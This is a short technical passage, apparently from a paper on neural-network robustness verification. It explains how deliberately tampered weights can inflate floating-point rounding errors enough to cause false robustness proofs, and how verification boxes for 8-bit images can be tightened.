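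A small constant chosen by guesswork isn't enough to cover rounding errors if someone has tampered with the network. Murray shows that deliberately altered weights can make these errors large enough to cause false proofs for ordinary test images at the usual radii, while barely changing the network's accuracy. The bound on rounding error grows with these weights, so the method can't prove anything at those radii.

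For 8-bit images, a side of the box that ends between two brightness levels can also be moved inwards to the nearest level without excluding any storable image. This can't lower the worst-case margin and will often raise it. One more call to the verifier shows whether the margin now exceeds δ.
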